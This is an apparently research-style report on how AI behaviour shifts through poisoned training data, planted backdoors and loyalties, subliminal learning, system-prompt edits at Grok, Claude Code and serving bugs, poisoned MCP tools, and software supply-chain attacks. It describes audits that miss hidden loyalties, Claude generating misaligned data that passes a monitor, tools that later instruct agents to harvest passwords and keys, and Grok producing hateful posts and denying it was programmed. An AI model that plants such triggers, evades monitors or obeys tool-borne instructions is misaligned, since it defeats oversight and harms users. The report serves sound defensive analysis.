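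The loyalty appeared in about 70 per cent of the conversations meant to activate it, at all three sizes. It appeared in at most 2.5 per cent of conversations without the right kind of user and at most 1 per cent of conversations with the wrong politician. On ordinary requests, the models were almost indistinguishable from the originals.

Lamerton and Roger then audited the models through conversation alone, as an outsider would. They questioned the models directly, wrote the start of a confession for them to continue, and had them write both sides of a dialogue. None of the five techniques detected anything when the auditor didn't know which politician to ask about, even if the auditor knew what kind of user would activate the loyalty. When the auditor knew the politician's name, the best technique succeeded in 17 per cent of attempts on one model, and most succeeded in far fewer. Petri,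 an automated auditing program, did little better.

An auditor with no particular suspect could test every pairing of a possible beneficiary and an activating condition. Covering 200 beneficiaries and 50 conditions, with 20 conversations for each pair, would take 200,000 conversations, and the list of conditions might not include the right one.

The loyalty was easier to detect in the training data. The researchers mixed the poisoned conversations with ordinary ones and asked Claude Haiku 4.5 to rate how concerning 100 random samples were. When one conversation in eight was poisoned, five of the seven samples with the highest rating were poisoned. When one in 32 was poisoned, one of the three samples with the highest rating was. These numbers are small, but a single alarming conversation is enough to start an investigation.

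A complicated loyalty may also need more data than a simple backdoor. A model trained in the same way to respond to a fixed phrase did so every time after fewer than 900 examples, whereas the loyalty reached 70 per cent only with the full training set. All this helps only if reviewers see the data the developer actually used. An insider who adds examples later, or who controls the monitor, can make the model disloyal while the reviewers see a clean dataset.

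Testing a model works better when the model isn't hiding anything. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) gave a human auditor and an automated agent three models trained to sabotage Anthropic openly and two harmless ones. The auditors identified all three saboteurs and raised no false alarms. A competent insider would presumably train the model to avoid detection, as Lamerton and Roger did.

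Even confirming that a model has a bias would not prove that somebody planted it. Qureshi, summarizing an interview with the researcher Owain Evans, reports that Claude gave lower probabilities that the AI investment bubble would burst when the user mentioned possibly investing in Anthropic, but not when the user mentioned Google or OpenAI. This bias could easily come from ordinary training at a company whose documents describe it favorably. To tell the difference, an investigator would need to know which examples the model was trained on and who added them.

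### Traits passed on by another model

Developers often train a new model, called the student, on text written by another model, called the teacher, which is cheaper than paying people to write it. If the teacher flatters people in its answers, the student will learn to flatter, and someone who read those answers carefully could predict this.

In 2025 Cloud and colleagues found that traits can also pass from one model to another through data in which no reader would find them, and called this subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes the basic experiment. The researchers told a teacher model that it was obsessed with cats, for example, and had it continue sequences of numbers such as 845, 778, 982. They then fine-tuned a student model on the numbers alone. When asked for its favourite animal, the student sometimes enthusiastically declared its love for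 cats. The effect appeared reliably in GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models, and also in the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B.

The teacher and the student have to start from the same model. A plausible explanation is that the instruction about cats slightly shifts all of the teacher's output, including the numbers, in a way that depends on its weights. When a student with the same weights learns to reproduce those numbers, the easiest adjustment also moves it towards the teacher in other respects. In a model with different weights, the same numbers would not be connected with cats in this way.

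Under this condition, a model trained on a competitor's output should not inherit hidden traits through number lists, though it may well pick up habits visible in the text. But a developer meets the condition if it repeats post-training on the same pre-trained model and lets the previous version write some of the examples. Vo and colleagues' ten generations of owl-preferring models also met it.

Researchers disagree about how robust the effect is. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes it to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that saves computing resources by training a small set of added weights and leaving the original ones unchanged. Clarke and colleagues did transfer a hidden trait by training all the weights of the small model Gemma-3-4b-it, but in most of those runs the trait disappeared as training continued. With a simpler training algorithm, it never appeared. Developers who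 use other training methods may therefore be less exposed to the effect than the original experiments suggest.

Clean data can weaken or strengthen the transfer of a trait here as well. According to Clarke and colleagues, earlier research found that a trait almost disappeared when an unbiased teacher wrote a quarter of the data. In their own experiments, which added a trigger, a teacher instructed to answer only in German wrote 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. A student trained on these lists never answered in German. After the researchers added 100,000 lists that the uninstructed model had written for other users, the student answered Michael in German 72 per cent of the time and everyone else in English.

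A trait less noticeable than German might pass to the student in the same way when a developer combines the output of several specialized teachers. Suppose the teacher for medical questions has become too deferential and the others have not. The student might then defer too readily only on medical questions, and general tests would miss it. The problem would not be visible in the numbers or answers, so to trace it the developer would need a record of which model wrote each example, what instructions that model had and which base model it came from.

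### What screening the data can miss

Reviewers who look only for harmful content will miss harmless-looking data that can make a model give harmful answers. Besides the Alpaca dataset, Qi and colleagues tried ten short conversations that contained nothing toxic but trained the model to see itself as completely obedient. Neither OpenAI's moderation tool nor GPT-4 flagged any of them, yet after training on them, GPT-3.5 Turbo's share of harmful answers rose from 0 to as much as 87.3 per cent.

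Screening has improved since then, but the models that might try to evade it have improved too. In *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*, Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues (2026) told Claude to write training data that would make a small research model misaligned. The data had to pass a monitor similar to those Anthropic uses in production, and Claude could practise against that monitor. Given enough attempts, Claude succeeded, mostly by placing the bad behaviour in fiction and role-play. An outside attacker would not normally have access to the monitor for practice, though an insider might, and Anthropic has other defences. Developers could use such examples to test and improve future monitors.

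It is more useful for a monitor to predict what training on many similar examples would do than to judge whether one example looks harmful. *Alignment Forecasting* (2026) asks a language model to make roughly this prediction for each row of a dataset and uses the answers to clean the data. But any row-by-row review treats each example as having its own effect, regardless of the rest of the dataset. In Clarke's experiments, the same 600 bird-name examples were nearly harmless in one dataset and created a working backdoor in another. A supplier who approves two datasets separately could therefore miss a problem that appears only when they are combined.

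The remedy is to train on the full mixture and test the resulting model as well. The test prompts should include features that distinguish one data source from another, such as a template, a system prompt or a subject area, because these are the most likely accidental triggers. Clarke and colleagues suggest removing or standardizing these features before mixing the data, but they have not tested this. The tests could still miss a trigger planted by an attacker, who can choose any trigger. Reading the data remains worthwhile for that case, since it exposed the loyalty that Lamerton and Roger planted in a model when conversation with the model did not.

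### From small models to frontier models

There is little good evidence that these effects fade as models grow. Emergent misalignment was stronger in GPT-4o than in the open models that researchers could study more closely. Fine-tuning on archaic bird names gave GPT-4.1 a broad 19th-century persona but had a much weaker effect on open-weight models, at least without the clean data. A more capable model may be better at finding the general pattern behind a narrow set of examples, which is useful if the examples are good but harmful if they are not.

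The evidence on reward hacking is closest to real practice, because Anthropic's experiment used its own production tasks and OpenAI's finding concerned its own training. Souly and colleagues found that larger models were no harder to poison, up to 13 billion parameters. Frontier models are far larger and go through much more post-training, so it is unknown whether 250 documents would be enough to create a lasting backdoor in one. The loyalty that Lamerton and Roger installed took hold equally well in models with 1.5 and 32 billion parameters, but they added it after all other training, when an insider could do so but an outsider usually couldn't.

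The results on clean data are the least certain to carry over. Clarke and colleagues tested only a tiny image classifier and two language models, of 4 and 8 billion parameters, and they made the poison themselves. When they trained Gemma-3-4b-it on 50,000 or more poisoned lists of numbers, it learned to answer Michael in German without any clean data. Whether clean data is needed therefore depends on the amount of poison, and nobody has yet measured the threshold for a frontier model.

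## How behaviour changes when the weights stay the same

A developer who screens every training example and tests every new set of weights can still release a version that behaves badly, because the system prompt, default settings, context handling, serving software and tool definitions also help determine F_v(x). An engineer can often change one of these in minutes.

### System prompts

Grok, xAI's chatbot, answers people on the social network X when they type @grok in a post. On 14 May 2025, it began bringing up false claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa, whatever the question was. According to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*, people had asked about HBO's name changes, a baseball player's salary and a wrestling match. xAI said somebody had made an unauthorized change to Grok's prompt at about 3:15 that morning, directing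 it to give a specific response on a political topic. The problem lasted a few hours. Grok denied that anyone had programmed it to promote the idea when CNBC asked.

xAI already had a review process for prompt changes, and whoever made the edit got around it. In the statement reproduced by IT-Online, xAI promised to publish Grok's prompts on the code-sharing site GitHub, to add checks so that employees could not change a prompt without review, and to have a team watch for bad answers around the clock. As heise's *Manipulation of the system prompt* points out, xAI did not explain how one person had been able to make the change unnoticed. It was also the second such case in three months. In February, Grok had briefly censored sources that accused Musk and Donald Trump of spreading misinformation, and an xAI co-founder blamed an employee who had changed the prompt without approval.

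The next incident began at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July 2025. xAI (2025) said an update to code upstream of the bot had unexpectedly appended 11 lines of discontinued instructions. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) reports that the next day Grok posted antisemitic replies, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler", in some cases without any prompting. xAI switched the bot off at 3:13 p.m. that day, about 16 hours after the update.

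Engineers then tried removing parts of the prompt and blamed three lines. One described Grok as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". Another told it to reflect the tone, context and language of the post it was answering, and the third told it to reply like a human and be engaging. xAI concluded that these lines had led Grok "to ignore its core values in certain circumstances" and to reinforce any hate speech already in a thread. Grok's own replies also stay in the thread, so a stateless bot told to match the tone of a conversation can make it nastier and then match that nastier tone in later replies.

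xAI had not changed the underlying model, and its other services built on Grok models were unaffected. This makes the July incident an unusually clear case of value drift without new weights. Grok became more willing to produce hateful posts, and it would have stayed that way until someone replaced the version. Somebody had presumably approved the 11 lines once, but for an earlier version of the bot. The May edit changed a narrower disposition, since it made Grok push one political claim instead of answering the question. The person who made that edit intended the change, but the company had not approved it.

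xAI only partly kept its May promises. The programmer Simon Willison, in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, noted that the line about political correctness appears nowhere in the history of the prompts xAI had published. Nobody outside the company could have objected to it. xAI updated the public collection by hand, and Willison suggested updating it automatically whenever a new prompt goes live. Even that might not have helped in July unless the published text included everything that other code added.

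The promised monitoring partly worked. Staff noticed the bad posts on the morning of 8 July, but the bot kept running until mid-afternoon. xAI says it tests changes to the bot before releasing them, including how the prompt and tools work with different kinds of X users. It did not say whether staff skipped those tests for the July update because nobody thought of it as a change to the bot, or ran them and missed the problem.

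After July, xAI deleted the lines, simulated the threads that had triggered Grok's behaviour and added further checks before release. It also kept publishing its prompts. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025) found in November that these included the X bot's prompt, while OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta published no prompts for their leading systems.

Grok's later scandals seem to have come from inputs. In March 2026, Reuters relayed a report that Grok had written racist posts in response to users' prompts. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's Grok Blames 'Prompt-Injection Glitch' After Falsely Accusing Creator* (2026) reports that in August Grok attributed another outburst to prompt injection, in which outside text misleads a model. Grok's explanation is weak evidence, given what it told CNBC.

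xAI's rules still pay less attention to prompts than to models. The risk framework that xAI (2026) adopted in June lists system prompts among the safeguards that enforce its refusal policy. But its examples of events that may call for a new evaluation include an updated model and a serious incident, not an edited prompt. A more general clause covers any reason to believe that the risk has materially changed. A prompt edit could qualify, provided that somebody recognizes its importance in time.

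### Default settings and context handling

Anthropic's three changes to Claude Code in the spring of 2026 did less dramatic damage than the Grok edits, but they lasted longer. The lower reasoning default was in place for 34 days, the bug that discarded earlier reasoning for 15 days, and the limit on answer length for four days.

Anthropic lowered the default effort level from high to medium because Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes thought for so long that the program appeared frozen. In internal tests, medium effort gave slightly worse results with much less delay on most tasks. The company announced the change inside the product, and users could reverse it with a command. Most kept the new default, even after Anthropic added a notice at startup and a selector for the effort level.

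This was a misjudged trade-off in competence, not value drift, because Anthropic intended it. But testing competence alone is not enough for such a change, because less reasoning can also expose bad dispositions, as it did in Kaplan's models.

The bug came from an attempt to save money. The serving software caches recent input but discards it after an hour's pause. Engineers meant the program to delete the agent's old reasoning once, when a user came back after such a pause, so that there would be less text to process. Instead, the program deleted reasoning again at every later turn. If the user sent a message while the agent was using a tool, the program also deleted the reasoning behind the current step.

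Suppose a programmer asks the agent to tidy up some payment code. The agent works out that a check that looks redundant protects another part of the program, so it leaves the check alone. When the programmer returns from lunch, the agent still has the code and the conversation, but its reason for keeping the check has been deleted, so it may well remove the check. Anthropic's users reported forgetfulness, repetition and odd choices of tool. They also used up their allowances faster, probably because each deletion made the cached text unusable.

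Besides code review, the change had passed unit tests (which check small pieces of code), end-to-end tests, automated verification and use by Anthropic's own staff. An internal experiment and a change to how the program displayed reasoning, both unrelated to the bug, made it harder to reproduce. The display change suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions. Engineers took more than a week to find the cause.

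The limit on answer length passed the first tests because they did not include the evaluation that later showed a 3 per cent drop. Drops of this size are also hard to detect. If the agent's success rate fell from 70 to 67 per cent, an engineer would need about 3,750 independent attempts with each version to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting it, though running both versions on the same tasks would reduce that number. When a team runs many evaluations, one may fall by 3 per cent by chance. Here, both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 showed the drop, which makes chance less likely.

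All three changes mainly affected competence, except perhaps the agent's move towards editing first, but a loss of competence can still be dangerous. Fortune (2026) reports that security professionals warned about the quality of the agent's code, and that some customers felt "gaslit" by the company's response to their complaints. Anthropic began investigating the complaints in early March but at first could not distinguish them from the usual variation in feedback.

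### Serving software

In August and early September 2025, three faults in Anthropic's serving software overlapped. The company runs Claude on chips made by Amazon, Nvidia and Google, and each kind needs its own adjustments.

The first fault sent ordinary requests to servers meant for very long contexts. It initially affected 0.8 per cent of requests to Claude Sonnet 4, according to Winsome Marketing. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) puts the share at 16 per cent in the worst hour, on 31 August. Kellogg's *Anthropic full postmortem* (2025) adds that the routing was "sticky", so a session that reached the wrong server tended to stay there. Kellogg suspects that these servers ran a differently trained model. If so, the affected customers were using different weights under the same name.

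Sticky routing concentrates misrouted requests in fewer sessions. If each session has 20 requests and 16 per cent of all requests go to the wrong server, independent routing of each request would give 97 per cent of sessions at least one misrouted request. With perfectly sticky routing, where every request in a session goes to the same server, 16 per cent of sessions would run entirely on the wrong server and the rest would be unaffected. Some users could therefore be very angry about a fault that most others never saw.

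The second fault was a wrong setting on servers with Google's chips, which corrupted the output as the software generated tokens. It affected Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 from 25 to 28 August and Sonnet 4 from 25 August to 2 September.

The third fault came from a compiler, a program that translates engineers' code into instructions for a chip. Serving software often chooses the next token from only the most probable candidates, and Anthropic used a fast, approximate method to find them. As Rootly explains, the compiler's error sometimes dropped the most probable token. Suppose the weights give the travel assistant a 90 per cent probability of writing "non-stop", 7 per cent for "connecting" and 3 per cent for "cheapest". If "non-stop" is dropped, the software has to choose between the other two, and the probability of "connecting" rises to 70 per cent. The weights and the calculation up to that point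 are right, but the assistant probably recommends the wrong flight. This fault affected Claude Haiku 3.5 for almost two weeks.

Anthropic described these faults as a loss of quality, and its account gives no sign of a change in values. But a missing token could in principle affect values. If the most probable first word of a reply begins a refusal and the software drops it, the model may comply instead. Refusals are therefore worth testing after a change to the serving software, including a switch to compressed weights, which no longer match the file the supplier signed.

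According to Anthropic's explanation, quoted in Willison (2025), its evaluations missed these faults partly because Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes. A coding agent that writes one wrong token may notice the error, correct it and still pass the test. Privacy rules also limited engineers' access to conversations that users had not submitted as feedback, so the engineers often could not examine the failures people were complaining about. Each fault also caused different symptoms on different chips, so the complaints did not point to any one cause.

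Anthropic promised more sensitive evaluations and better tools for investigating complaints. On Hacker News, the programmer Mike Hearn criticized this emphasis on evaluations and the apparent lack of unit tests. He said the published test for the compiler bug only printed its results. He has a good point, because a unit test could directly check whether the list of candidates includes the most probable token. It could catch the error before it spoiled an entire answer, provided it ran under the conditions that trigger the bug.

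By April 2026, Anthropic was able to confirm immediately that its serving software had not caused the complaints about Claude Code. But its evaluations again failed to reproduce the problems users reported, this time because the faults were in the agent's own software.

### Tools that change after approval

Many agents use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting to servers that offer tools. Trail of Bits' *Jumping the line* (2025) explains that the agent's program requests a list of tools from each server and adds their descriptions to the model's context. A description can therefore work like a line that an outsider has added to the system prompt, and it can influence the model even if the agent never uses the tool.

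People usually approve a tool when they install it, but the tool may change later. HOL's *MCP Tool Poisoning* describes a flaw that the security firm Check Point found in the code editor Cursor in 2025. Once a team member had approved a tool's configuration file, Cursor accepted every later edit to the file without asking again. Anyone who could write to the team's repository could submit a harmless configuration and replace it with a malicious one after approval.

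A tool server can also change its descriptions by itself. *Deadbugz* (Fogel, 2026) reports an attack, still active that August, in which attackers offered a server called productivity-suite through public proposals to change other people's code. At first, the server lists tools for formatting and summarizing text. After three tool calls, it sends the agent new instructions to look for passwords, access keys and command history, so a reviewer who reads the descriptions and tries the tool twice will find nothing wrong.

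In such a case, the operator has not really fixed the tool definitions before the session begins, so they are more like an input than part of the version. An agent that obeys the new instructions has the same dispositions as before, including a readiness to trust its tools. The operator can regain some control by having the program compare each tool description with the approved one and stop if they differ.

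That comparison would not have caught postmark-mcp, a package that let AI agents send email. It imitated an official library of the same name from the email company Postmark, which was not involved. According to ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package* (2025), a developer uploaded the package on 15 September 2025 and released version 1.0.16 two days later. The new version worked as before but also secretly sent the developer a copy of every email.

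Koi Security, which discovered the theft, estimated that 1,500 installations a week were compromised. The agents behaved as before, with the same values and competence. They asked the tool to send a message, and the tool reported that it had done so. Finding the problem required reading the tool's code or watching where the emails went, because test questions to the model would not have exposed it. The developer deleted the package after Koi made contact, but The Stack warned that people who had installed it still had to remove it from their machines and replace any passwords or keys that might have leaked.

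An operator can avoid this kind of surprise by staying on one version of a package and reading the changes before upgrading. This doesn't work for a tool that runs on someone else's server, because the owner can replace the code without showing the operator the changes.

### Reading an edit and testing its effects

Unlike weights, prompts and code are readable line by line, and people can also compare two versions. In *Claude system prompts as a git timeline* (2026), Willison turned the prompts that Anthropic publishes for its Claude chat products into a history showing which lines changed and when. But these prompts do not cover the API, and Willison had earlier found that they left out the descriptions of the model's tools.

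Reviewers catch a harmful prompt edit most easily when it states its purpose openly. A reviewer who saw the May edit to Grok's prompt would probably have stopped it, since it told the bot what to say about a political topic. But two of the three lines that xAI blamed in July look like ordinary advice for a social media bot. To see the problem, a reviewer would have had to imagine the bot following "reflect the tone" when replying to a neo-Nazi. Patrick Hall, who teaches data ethics at George Washington University, told NPR (*Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'*, 2025) that language models do not precisely understand their system prompts and are still only predicting the next word. A reviewer can therefore understand an instruction and still be wrong about how the model will respond to it.

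Testing each line separately has limits too. With the 11 lines added to Grok's prompt, an engineer could run 11 tests, leaving out one line each time. But if either of two lines is enough to cause the harm, it will continue when only one is removed, so neither will appear to be the cause. Testing every pair takes another 55 tests, and there are 2,048 possible combinations. Anthropic found such an interaction when its limit on length hurt coding in combination with other changes to the prompt. It is therefore more practical to test the complete prompt against the previous one on a wide range of tasks, and to test its parts separately only if something has gone wrong.

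Anthropic says it will run a broad set of evaluations on each model for every change to Claude Code's prompt. It also wants more of its staff to use the same build as the public, since the context bug had been hard to reproduce inside the company. Code review may also improve. Opus 4.7 found the bug when engineers gave it the faulty change and the other repositories the change depended on, while Opus 4.6 did not.

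## What software supply chain attacks and faulty updates teach

Software companies shipped harmful updates long before anyone sold AI agents, and investigators have worked out in detail how some of them happened. In the SolarWinds, xz Utils and axios cases, attackers put malicious code into products that customers already trusted. In July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike crashed millions of computers with a faulty update that involved no attacker.

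### SolarWinds

SolarWinds makes Orion, a program that companies and government agencies use to manage their networks. Intruders got into the build machines, which turn the source code that programmers write into the program that customers install, and left a tool there that investigators call Sunspot. According to SC Media, whenever Sunspot detected that Orion was being built, it replaced one source file with a version containing a backdoor (in ordinary software, hidden code that lets an attacker in).

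The security company CrowdStrike helped with the investigation, and CrowdStrike's *SUNSPOT* explains that the intruders designed the tool to avoid making the developers suspicious. The tool kept the backdoor out of the build logs and checked that the swap wouldn't cause errors. The developers could have reviewed all the code they had written without finding the backdoor.

According to Krebs on Security (2021), the intruders first added only test code to an Orion update, in October 2019. By February 2020 they were inserting the real backdoor, and SolarWinds signed the infected update and sent it to customers. A digital signature lets a customer's computer check that a file comes from the company and hasn't been altered since the company signed it, and both were true of the infected update.

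FireEye's *SUNBURST Additional Technical Details* describes a backdoor that could lie dormant for up to two weeks before fetching commands, and whose network traffic imitated that of SolarWinds' Orion software. FireEye, a security company, discovered it in December 2020 while investigating a break-in to its own systems, about ten months after the intruders began inserting it. Two customers had earlier reported problems to SolarWinds' support staff that, in hindsight, were probably signs of the attack.

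If SolarWinds had built Orion a second time on a separate machine and compared the two programs, it would probably have caught the change, possibly as early as the rehearsal. This check works only if the intruders don't control both machines and the same source code always produces the same program.

### xz Utils

xz Utils is a free set of compression tools that most Linux systems include. One volunteer had maintained it for years. Somebody using the name Jia Tan began sending him useful patches in 2021, while other accounts, probably fake, complained that the project was moving too slowly. He gradually gave Jia Tan more responsibility, including the right to publish releases.

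Jia Tan published version 5.6.0 in late February 2024 and version 5.6.1 on 9 March, both with a backdoor that affected remote logins on some systems. Hackaday's *Security Alert* (2024) explains that most of the malicious code was in the public repository, disguised as compressed test files. The part that activated it was only in the release archives, the bundles that Linux distributors download, so someone who read the repository would have seen nothing suspicious.

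Andres Freund, a database developer, noticed that logins on his test machine were using too much processor time. A failed login took about 0.8 seconds instead of 0.3. A memory-checking tool also reported errors, and he traced both symptoms to the compression library, though he wasn't a security analyst (Xygeni, *XZ Backdoor Attack*). At first he suspected that only one distributor's copy was infected. He published his findings in *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise* (Freund, 2024) on 29 March, about five weeks after the first bad release. By then the backdoor had reached several test editions of Linux but not the stable editions that most servers run.

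Signatures did not help here either, because Jia Tan could sign releases. On the day of the discovery, Liguori (2024) advised on the same mailing list against trusting even the older archives from the project's site, since the attacker could have altered and re-signed them. Comparing the release archive with the repository would have revealed the extra code. But release archives often contain automatically generated files that the repository lacks, so a busy distributor might well have ignored the difference.

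### CrowdStrike

CrowdStrike's Falcon sensor runs deep inside Windows and looks for signs of an attack. The company updates the sensor's program fairly cautiously, but it also sends out small configuration files several times a day that tell the program what to look for. According to CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024), it released one such file at 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024 to gather data on possible new attack techniques. Windows computers that received the file crashed, about 8.5 million by Microsoft's estimate.

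The Hacker News (2024) reports that the cause was a mismatch in the number of inputs. The company's checking program approved the new file on the assumption that there would be 21 inputs, but the sensor supplied only 20. Earlier files had accepted any value for the 21st input, so the sensor never had to read it. The new file required a particular value, which made the sensor read memory that it shouldn't have.

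CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but many of the crashed computers could no longer start normally, and people had to repair them by hand. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) reports that about 99 per cent of Windows sensors were back online on 29 July, ten days later.

The faulty file came from CrowdStrike, and nobody had tampered with it. CrowdStrike would have seen the crash if it had loaded the file on one ordinary Windows machine before releasing it. Releasing it to a small share of customers first would have limited the damage.

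### axios

axios is a free JavaScript library that programs use to make web requests. Wright, in *Axios NPM Supply Chain Compromise*, puts its downloads at more than 100 million a week. Developers get it from npm, a public registry of packages. In March 2026 an attacker tricked its lead maintainer with an impersonated contact, a fake Slack workspace and a video meeting, put malware on his computer and took his npm credentials.

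According to Trend Micro's timeline, the attacker published a harmless package called plain-crypto-js on the morning of 30 March, so that it would not look brand new the next day. A malicious version followed at 23:59 UTC. Automatic scanners flagged it as malware six minutes later, but at 00:21 the attacker still published a new version of axios that depended on it.

Endor Labs compared the new version of axios with the previous one and found that only one of its 86 files had changed. That file listed plain-crypto-js as a dependency, though axios never used it. Installing axios also installed plain-crypto-js, which then ran a program that gave the attacker remote control of the computer. Trend Micro adds that the malware then deleted itself and left a clean decoy in its place.

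Another contributor tried to respond, but according to Safety's *Axios NPM package has been compromised and is installing malware*, the attacker used the maintainer's GitHub account to delete a public warning. The contributor lacked the rights to lock that account and had to ask npm's staff to remove the packages. People could install the bad versions until about 03:40, more than three hours after the scanners' first alarm. At its usual rate, axios would have been downloaded about two million times in that period, though many of those downloads would have been of older versions.

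VentureBeat reports that the axios project had already adopted a more secure way of publishing and a standard for recording how packages are made, but a stolen long-lived token still worked. If npm had accepted axios releases only from the project's own build system, the token alone would not have been enough to publish one.

| | SolarWinds | xz Utils | CrowdStrike | axios |
|---|---|---|---|---|
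| Where the change entered | Build machine | Release archive and test files | Configuration file | Package registry |
| Who reviewed it | Nobody saw the altered file | The attacker was a maintainer | A faulty checking program | Nobody on the project |
| Signature or credentials | Valid company signature | Valid signature by the attacker | Genuine company file | Maintainer's stolen token |
| Who noticed | FireEye, after its own break-in | Freund, through slow logins | Customers, through crashes | Automatic scanners |
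| Time to discovery | About ten months | About five weeks | Minutes | Six minutes, then over three hours to removal |
| Control that would probably have worked | Second, independent build | Comparing archive and repository | Loading the file on one machine | Accepting releases only from the build system |

### Signatures, data and people

A signature shows who signed a file and that the file has not changed since, but not whether its contents are safe. SolarWinds signed a backdoor because its own build machine had produced it, and a supplier of AI models could just as easily sign weights that someone had poisoned during training. Signatures still stop an outsider from swapping the file on its way to the customer, which is probably why these attackers went after the people and machines that make releases.

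CrowdStrike's mistake was to treat a configuration file as less dangerous than code. The company had reason to hurry, because a file describing a new attack is of little use a week late, but testing the file by loading it on one machine takes only minutes. AI companies have made similar mistakes with system prompts and default settings. A sensible rule would base the amount of testing on how much damage a change could do, whether it is to code, data or a line in a prompt.

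Checks on a person or a routine tend to weaken as people come to trust them. Jia Tan earned that trust with about two years of real work. The axios attacker exploited trust that a legitimate maintainer had earned, and VentureBeat counts three npm compromises in seven months that began with a maintainer's stolen credentials. Requiring a second person to approve each release would have made both Jia Tan's attack and the axios attack harder. Large AI developers have the staff to do this, but a project run by one volunteer often can't.

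CrowdStrike trusted its faulty file because earlier files of the same type had worked. That was weak evidence, since none of them had used the 21st input. Similarly, a developer whose last 20 prompt edits did no harm has learned little about the next one if it changes something the others did not.

Chance played a large part in two of the discoveries. Freund was not looking for a backdoor, and FireEye might not have found the one in Orion if the intruders had left FireEye alone. Deliberate checks sometimes work too, as the scanners did in the axios case. Xygeni also mentions a user who warned the company Codecov in 2021 that one of its scripts didn't match its published checksum, a short code computed from a file's contents. Nobody can say how often chance matters overall, because unnoticed attacks don't appear in any list of cases.

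Customers can also wait before installing a new release. Datadog Security Labs, whose company was affected by the axios attack, recommends this "cooldown". A one-day delay would have avoided the bad axios versions, but a month would not have been long enough for the first bad release of xz or for SolarWinds. Waiting also delays security fixes, and it works only if someone else is looking for problems in the meantime.

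### How far the analogy holds for models

An agent's scaffold is ordinary software and may well include packages such as axios, so these attacks can compromise it directly. Training data, system prompts and training code are also readable, and the same controls apply to them, but the analogy is weaker for weights.

Endor Labs could compare two versions of axios and point to the one line that had changed. Further training typically changes a large share of a model's weights by small amounts, and none of them can be read as an instruction such as "defer to this politician". Researchers can sometimes find internal features linked to bad behaviour, as OpenAI did for emergent misalignment, but that is very different from reading a program. After finding the backdoor in Orion, investigators could read its code and list what it was able to do, whereas finding one bad behaviour in a model doesn't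 show what else the same training changed.

Independent builds are also much harder for models. Repeating a large training run is very expensive, and the result would probably differ anyway. Computers round results, so the order of additions matters. In standard computer arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. Chips working in parallel don't always add numbers in the same order, and training can magnify these tiny differences over many steps. So if a developer retrains a model and gets different weights, that doesn't show that anyone tampered with the first run. Engineers can force a fixed order, but this slows training somewhat, so exact repetition is more realistic for small runs.

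CrowdStrike's file crashed nearly every machine that loaded it, so one test would have been enough to reveal the fault. If an update made an agent skip a safety check in one session out of 1,000, a test of a single session would miss the fault 99.9 per cent of the time. A tester would need to run about 3,000 sessions for a 95 per cent chance of seeing it at least once. Customers would see no crash, and the agent would otherwise seem to work normally.

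Freund found the xz backdoor because the extra instructions it ran took time. A poisoned model would probably lack this clue as well. In most models, the amount of computation per token hardly depends on the values of the weights, so a poisoned model runs about as fast as a clean one.

One big advantage of models is that testers can question them in plain language as often as the budget allows. If a million independent test sessions produce no harmful result, the true rate on requests of that kind is probably below 3 in a million, since a rate of 3 in a million would produce at least one harmful result 95 per cent of the time. Few other products get a test this sensitive before release, although an agent that handles 100 million such requests a day could still do harm 300 times a day at that rate.

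Statelessness makes these tests more reliable. The backdoor in Orion could stay dormant for two weeks after installation, long enough to outlast a short trial. A stateless agent cannot count the days since its release, so it can delay a change in behaviour this way only if its input indicates the time. If the scaffold puts the date in the prompt, an attacker could train a model to change its behaviour after a certain date, and testers would have to try later dates to detect the change.

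The calculation above applies only to requests like those in the test. If a backdoor is triggered by three particular words in order, from a list of 10,000, there are a trillion possible triggers, and a million random guesses have about a one-in-a-million chance of including the right one. The advantage is therefore greatest against accidents, which tend to affect many ordinary requests, and smallest against a competent attacker who chooses a rare trigger.

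### The supplier as a path of change

In all these cases, the supplier would have stopped the change if it had known. A customer may also worry about changes that its supplier makes on purpose. This worry became central to a legal dispute between Anthropic and the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War.

The US Department of Defense had used Claude Gov, a set of models for national security work, since March 2025. Anthropic's terms prohibited using them for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. The department demanded a contract that allowed all lawful uses, and Anthropic refused on 26 February 2026. The next day, Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the department to designate the company a supply chain risk, a label that excludes a supplier from sensitive systems.

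The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) shows how the department's technical argument then changed. In a four-page memo, Under Secretary Emil Michael warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or alter its behaviour in the middle of a military operation, and that Claude could "drift", getting worse as Anthropic introduced new data. The department did not rebut Anthropic's evidence that it cannot access, alter or shut down a model on the department's systems, and that a deployed model does not change by itself.

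On 17 March, Michael still wrote about interference during an operation. A week later, he discussed only the risk from model updates, and the government's lawyers later argued that Anthropic might supply a "poisoned" new version. The department's conclusion was much the same as that of the argument about stateless agents, that the risk lies in the next version.

Judge Rita Lin agreed that many suppliers of military software could try to hide unwanted functions in an update. But she found no reason to believe Anthropic would do this, and on 27 August she ruled that the designation was unlawful retaliation for the company's public criticism. The designation also didn't fit the law it was based on, which concerns an "adversary" who may sabotage a system. Lin noted in the order that the department and outside cloud providers test each new Claude model before use and compare its behaviour with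 baselines, without Anthropic's supervision. The government did not explain in its record why such tests would miss drift or hidden biases.

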